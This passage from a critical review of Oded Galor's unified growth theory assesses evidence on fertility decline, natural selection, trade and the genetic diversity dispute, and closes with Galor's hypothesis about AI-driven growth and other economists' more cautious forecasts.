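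Blanc (2024), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, attributes France's early fertility decline to secularisation. Fertility fell earlier where people had turned away from the Catholic Church, which opposed birth control. Blanc also used family trees to compare migrants' children who lived in the same place but had inherited the attitudes of different regions. This helps to separate the effect of culture from that of local wages or schools.

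Galor accepts that culture explains the early French decline, but attributes most of the sharp fall after 1870 to economic forces and faster technological change. Murphy's 2009 study of France between 1876 and 1896 offers some support for this. More education and a smaller gap between men's and women's literacy were both associated with lower fertility. Higher income was associated with higher fertility, and mortality had no effect.

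If a change in beliefs could bring down fertility in France while it was still largely rural, a rising return to education was not necessary for a demographic transition. Beliefs may also have contributed to the later declines elsewhere, and if schools helped spread those beliefs, education would look like the cause. But smaller families did not make France the first industrial economy, which is consistent with the view that growth also requires fast technological progress.

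Madsen and Strulik (2023), in *Testing unified growth theory*, tried to test the whole chain from technology through education to fertility, using data for 21 OECD countries between 1750 and 2000. They first estimated how much technological progress, measured by patents and other indicators, raised education. They then tested whether the part of education explained by technology lowered fertility, and found that it did, even after controlling for income, mortality and the gender wage gap. This is the most direct cross-country test of Galor's mechanism, and the results support it.

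The test is valid only if technology affected fertility solely through education or the other factors that Madsen and Strulik measured. New technology also brought railways, newspapers, city life and better contraceptives, any of which could have reduced births without making education more valuable. In addition, the countries in the sample all eventually became rich, and in all of them invention and schooling rose while fertility fell over the same two centuries. Because the trends are so similar, it is hard to tell which caused which, even with careful statistics.

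Galor argues that the fall in fertility, whatever its cause, raised incomes in three ways. Slower population growth left more capital and infrastructure for each worker, parents could invest more in each child, and for a time a larger share of the population was of working age. The third gain fades as the smaller generations grow up and the larger ones retire.

### Invention or skills

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Mokyr for explaining growth driven by innovation. Aghion and Howitt model growth as a series of inventions, each of which gives a firm a monopoly until a better product displaces the firm's own. Mokyr explains why invention in western Europe continued instead of fading as it had before. In his account, the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment linked knowledge of how nature works to knowledge of how to make things, so that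 each improved the other, and Britain's institutions made it hard for established interests to block new techniques.

Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, praises this work but argues that it explains only part of economic growth. He attributes today's gaps between rich and poor countries mostly to when each country escaped stagnation, and much less to how fast it grew afterwards. Most countries could adopt the technology they needed from abroad, but skill shortages, high fertility and slow social adaptation held them back. He adds that the Malthusian trap had wiped out the gains from earlier inventions.

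The argument works best for countries that industrialised late. They could import machines far more easily than an educated workforce, and in Galor's account the imported technology then raised the demand for education and lowered fertility, as it had in Europe. The argument works less well for Britain, where decades of invention came before mass schooling and smaller families, and where the skills that mattered most at first belonged to a few thousand craftsmen. Mokyr explains the start of Britain's industrialisation better. Galor's claim about the other countries is plausible, but in his 2026 paper he does not estimate how much of the difference in their timing came from skills and fertility and how much from the other factors he lists, which are institutions, geography and colonial rule.

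## Why some societies escaped earlier, and what Galor expects next

Galor devotes the second half of *The Journey of Humanity* to why some societies escaped stagnation long before others. Those that escaped later fell far behind in income. Galor and Mountford (2008), in *Trading Population for Productivity*, cite Maddison's estimates that income per person in the richest region was about 3 times that in the poorest in 1820 and 19 times in 1998. The 2000 model follows a single economy in which everyone has the same preferences, so it cannot explain this gap on its own. Galor and his co-authors have added differences between families, trade between countries, and influences that go back to prehistory.

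### Families that invested in their children

In *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, Galor and Moav (2002) let families differ in how much they care about their children's education. Parents maximise (1−γ) ln c + γ(ln n + β ln h), where c is their own consumption, n the number of children and h each child's human capital. The new term, β, is the weight parents give to a child's human capital relative to the number of children, and children inherit it. When technology hardly changes, only parents with a high β educate their children.

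At the same income, high-β parents have fewer children, because an educated child takes more of their time. In the Malthusian regime they could still leave more descendants, because education raised their earnings, and near subsistence a small rise in earnings frees a lot of time for raising children.

Suppose an uneducated adult can spare 15% of their time for children, and each child takes 15%, so the adult raises one. An educated neighbour earns 5% more and can therefore spare 19%. Each of the neighbour's children takes 17% because they are educated too, so the neighbour raises 1.12 children. If nothing else changes, the ratio of educated to uneducated families triples in ten generations.

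As high-β families spread, average education rises and technology speeds up. Once their share of the population passes a critical level, the stagnant steady state disappears, as it does in the 2000 model when the population becomes large enough. This mechanism does not depend on population size, so the objections to the scale effect do not apply. Galor and Moav also use the model to argue that earlier bursts of invention faded because too few families responded by educating their children.

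The advantage reverses when people become richer. Above subsistence, both kinds of parents spend the same share of their time on children, so those who prefer larger families have more children. In the model, these parents eventually make up the whole population. Growth slows but continues, because by then technology changes fast enough that even they choose to educate their children.

This favourable outcome depends on how weak the preference for education can become. Collins, Baer and Weber (2014) simulated the model in *Economic growth and evolution* and reproduced a long stagnation followed by a take-off. But when they introduced people with a very strong preference for having many children, through migration or mutation, the economy could fall back into Malthusian conditions, as Collins (2011) explains in *Natural selection and the collapse of economic growth*. Galor and Moav had conceded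 in a footnote that they would need an extra assumption to rule this out.

### Could selection have worked this way?

In the model, traits can be inherited genetically or culturally. Galor and Moav note that cultural transmission would probably be faster, since children can learn their parents' attitudes in a single generation. They point out that genetic traits can also spread within a few thousand years, as the ability to digest milk in adulthood did among some populations after they domesticated dairy animals. They also cite studies of Danish twins in which genes accounted for slightly more than a quarter of the variation in family size.

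Galor and Moav chose a preference for educating children, rather than intelligence, as the trait under selection because they thought intelligence might have stopped changing long before farming began. Before farming, they argue, most people lived in tribes that shared food and childcare, so parents who invested more in their own children gained little. Selection could favour such parents only after nuclear families emerged. They admit that historical data can hardly confirm any of this, and the evidence they offer is anecdotal. For example, they note that European universities grew faster than the population from the eleventh century onwards.

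Galor has since cited a 2024 study of ancient DNA by Akbari and colleagues as evidence that a predisposition towards education has spread in western Asia and Europe over the past 9,000 years. The study tracked gene variants associated with longer schooling today. Nobody knows what effect those variants had on people who had no schools, so the finding only weakly supports the idea that the desire to educate children grew.

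The best-known test comes from Quebec. In *Human Genealogy Reveals a Selective Advantage to Moderate Fecundity* (2019), Galor and Klemp used the family trees of nearly half a million people who lived there between 1608 and 1800. They measured fecundity, the biological capacity to have children, by the time between a couple's marriage and their first birth. The most fecund couples had the most children, but moderately fecund couples had the most descendants several generations later. In an earlier version, *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (2014), Galor and Klemp reported that children of highly fecund parents were less likely to survive and received less education.

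These results show that having more children could mean having fewer great-grandchildren, but not that a preference for education was spreading. Galor and Moav themselves described selection for moderate fecundity as an alternative mechanism with different testable implications, because a couple who conceive slowly may want as many children as anyone else. Natural selection also requires the trait to run in families, but Klemp and Weisdorf, who used the same measure in England, treated it as biological luck.

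Even the direction of selection is uncertain. One earlier version of the Quebec study put the most successful level of fecundity below the population's median, which would have favoured a shift towards smaller families. The 2019 working paper put that level above the average. If the later estimate is right, selection would on balance have made people more fecund, which is the opposite of what Galor's theory requires.

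Quebec was also unusual in that a small group of settlers had far more land than they could use. Galor argues that this resembles the conditions people met as they first spread across the planet, and infers that similar selection took place then. That is hard to reconcile with the 2002 paper, in which selection for investing in children hardly operates before farming. Evidence from crowded farming societies is more relevant. Galor cites a study by de la Croix and colleagues, which found that English families between 1541 and 1851 that invested more in their children had more who survived to adulthood. This fits the theory, but doesn't show whether the surviving children passed on the same inclination, or whether it ever became common enough to affect technology.

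### How trade could widen the gap

Selection might help explain when stagnation ended, but Galor and Moav say little about why two societies with similar families would escape at different times. Galor and Mountford argue that once one country had a lead, international trade extended it.

Their model has two goods. Modern manufacturing needs skilled workers, while farming uses unskilled ones. Parents care about their children's combined earnings, and a skilled child takes more time to raise. They therefore train a child only if the higher skilled wage makes up for the extra time. If a skilled child takes one and a half times as long to raise, for example, the skilled wage must be at least one and a half times the unskilled wage.

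When the two countries begin to trade, the technologically advanced one specialises in manufactured goods. Its demand for skilled workers rises, so parents have fewer children and educate more of them. The other country specialises in farm goods, which reduces its demand for skill. Its families also gain from trade, but they use much of the gain to raise more unskilled children. When those children grow up, unskilled labour becomes even more abundant, which strengthens the specialisation and further delays the country's demographic transition.

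Income per person can therefore diverge even if trade raises total output equally fast in both countries. Suppose output grows by 2% a year in each, while population grows by 0.5% in the industrial country and 1.5% in the agricultural one. After a century, the ratio of the industrial country's income per person to the agricultural country's will be 2.7 times what it was at the start. In the historical data, the ratio of western European to Asian income per person nearly tripled between 1820 and 1998, while Asia's population nearly doubled relative to western Europe's.

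Galor and Mountford tested the idea with recent data from many countries. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, more trade relative to the size of the economy was associated with lower fertility and more education, while among other countries it was associated with higher fertility and less education. Galor also cites a 2023 study of 223 countries from 1962 to 2019 that found a similar contrast.

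Both tests cover a period after most of the gap had opened, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much it mattered in the nineteenth century. South Korea is an exception. Its export boom began in the 1960s with textiles and other goods that required little schooling, yet schooling spread quickly and fertility fell sharply. Evidently a country can start with simple exports and move on to more demanding ones, particularly if its government invests in education. The mechanism is more plausible for colonies, whose rulers often had little interest in schools or local industry. It operates only once one country has better technology, so it cannot explain where that lead came from.

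### Older causes and the dispute over genetic diversity

Galor traces these leads to institutions and culture, which were themselves shaped by geography. He argues that fertile soil and a favourable climate encouraged people to plan for the future, because farmers who waited for a harvest were well rewarded. Where land suited large plantations, institutions often enriched a small elite and neglected schooling. Early farming, which depended on domesticable species, gave some places a technological head start, but in his view that advantage has since disappeared because specialising in agriculture now brings few technological benefits.

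The most disputed cause on his list is genetic diversity. As people spread out from East Africa, each departing group carried only part of its parent group's genetic diversity, so diversity declines with distance along the migration route. In *The "Out of Africa" Hypothesis, Human Genetic Diversity, and Comparative Economic Development* (2013), Ashraf and Galor argued that these differences in diversity still affect income. In their account, a more diverse population has a wider range of skills and ideas, which helps it innovate, but its members find it harder to trust one another and cooperate. Intermediate diversity should therefore be best for prosperity.

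Ashraf and Galor measured diversity as the probability that two random people from a population differ at a given place in their DNA. They had direct genetic data for only 21 countries, so they predicted diversity from migration distance for a larger sample of 145. Countries with intermediate diversity had denser populations in 1500 and, after an adjustment for later migration, higher incomes in 2000. By their estimates, one percentage point more diversity would raise income per person by 41% in Bolivia, the least diverse country, and one point less would raise it by 21% in Ethiopia, the most diverse.

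Jade d'Alpoim Guedes and colleagues, including anthropologists and geneticists, attacked the study in *Is Poverty in Our Genes?* (2013). They considered its population figures for 1500 unreliable; the figures came from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which Guinnane later criticised on similar grounds. Guedes and colleagues also objected that countries are not independent observations, since their populations share ancestors and have mixed, and that little about how people behave can be inferred from the genetic data. Several critics warned that the idea of an ideal level of diversity could be used to justify ethnic cleansing.

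Ashraf and Galor replied that the critics had misunderstood them. They said they used genetic diversity as a proxy for cultural, historical and biological differences that cannot be measured directly, and that their statistical methods accounted for the links between populations.

This answers the charge that they thought genes determined income, but it makes their figures for Bolivia and Ethiopia hard to interpret, because if diversity is only a proxy, changing it need not change income. The hump shape also depends heavily on Africa and the Americas, which lie towards opposite ends of the migration route. Both suffered conquest and colonial rule, which could explain their low incomes in 2000. That history cannot explain the pattern in 1500, but the population figures for that year are especially unreliable for those two regions. In 2015 the geneticists Noah Rosenberg and Jonathan Kang repeated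 the analysis with data from more populations and found no support for the claim.

Neither the core model nor Galor and Mountford's argument relies on the claim about genetic diversity. If that claim were wrong, Galor would lose one explanation of why some societies developed faster than others. His theory would be weakened more if the selection theory were wrong, because he would have to rely more on the scale effect to explain how stagnation ended.

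### Does the theory explain too much?

In his 2025 survey, Galor compares unified growth theory to physicists' search for a theory of everything, and writes that without his theory the history of development would be a mere chronology of events. This claim is hard to sustain for the second half of *The Journey of Humanity*, which relies heavily on other people's theories. Its argument about domesticable species comes from Jared Diamond, its argument about plantations from Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff, and much of its argument about institutions from Douglass North, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

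Galor's 2026 paper brings these theories into one model by describing how institutions, culture and geography can change the strength of each link in it, such as how much a larger population speeds up invention or how readily parents respond to a demand for skills. But the model does not determine how large these effects are, so they can account for almost any order of escape. Dinopoulos's complaint that most of the historical evidence in the 2011 book was only suggestive therefore applies especially to the explanation of which societies escaped first.

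Galor does not think these old influences fix a country's future. He wants governments to design policies around their own country's history and expects no single policy to suit every country. The advice is sensible, though one could accept it without accepting his account of prehistory.

### Falling populations

More than half of the world's countries now have fertility below the replacement level, at which each generation just replaces itself. In his 2025 survey, Galor argues that fertility could stay below that level permanently, so that population would keep shrinking. This goes further than the 2000 model, which made no firm prediction about long-run population.

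Galor does not expect this to cause economic collapse. He argues that low fertility could again leave more capital for each worker and more education for each child. More women can also take paid work, and employers have a stronger reason to adopt AI. He concedes that the number of retired people per worker will rise, but thinks productivity could rise enough to compensate. If the number of retirees per worker doubled and each worker produced twice as much, the same share of output could support every retiree at the old standard of living. But most retirees expect pensions and medical care to improve as wages rise, and if they do, higher productivity would offset much less of the added cost.

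A shrinking population poses a more basic problem for the 2000 model, because the scale effect then slows technological progress. Galor answers that AI will speed up innovation even as the population falls. AI would then partly replace population growth, which drives technological progress in the original model, but the historical evidence for the theory does not bear on whether it can.

### A third great transition

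Galor develops this idea in *The Third Great Transition*, a theoretical paper from November 2026. He starts from the puzzle that AI has improved rapidly, yet economy-wide productivity has not accelerated. He hypothesizes that steady growth could conceal an approaching transformation comparable to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

In the model, economies follow a balanced growth path, along which productivity grows at a steady rate. Advances in AI bring diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier, which keeps AI capability growing at the same rate as technological knowledge. If both grew by 5% a year, the ratio between them would stay constant, but AI capability would double about every 14 years and eventually pass any fixed threshold.

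Galor assumes there is a threshold beyond which AI can innovate without people. Once AI crosses it, AI systems improve their successors, and the old growth path ceases to exist. Growth then either settles at a much higher steady rate or keeps accelerating. The structure resembles that of the 2000 model, except that AI capability, rather than population, builds up before growth visibly changes.

The evidence for the historical theory is not evidence for this hypothesis about the future. Steady productivity growth cannot confirm it either, because growth before the threshold would look the same whether or not a transformation was coming. In the historical model, faster technological change raises the return to educating a child. That might not hold if AI could adapt to new technology and invent on its own.

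Other economists doubt the economy would respond so strongly. The American economy has grown at a stable rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* accepts that automating intelligence could speed up this growth, but argues that "weak links" would slow the acceleration, because when some tasks become almost free, output depends on the tasks that remain slow. Desktop computers now give people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but have not made them anywhere near 100 million times as productive.

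In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. They make no prediction for 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with Galor's view of where growth eventually leads.
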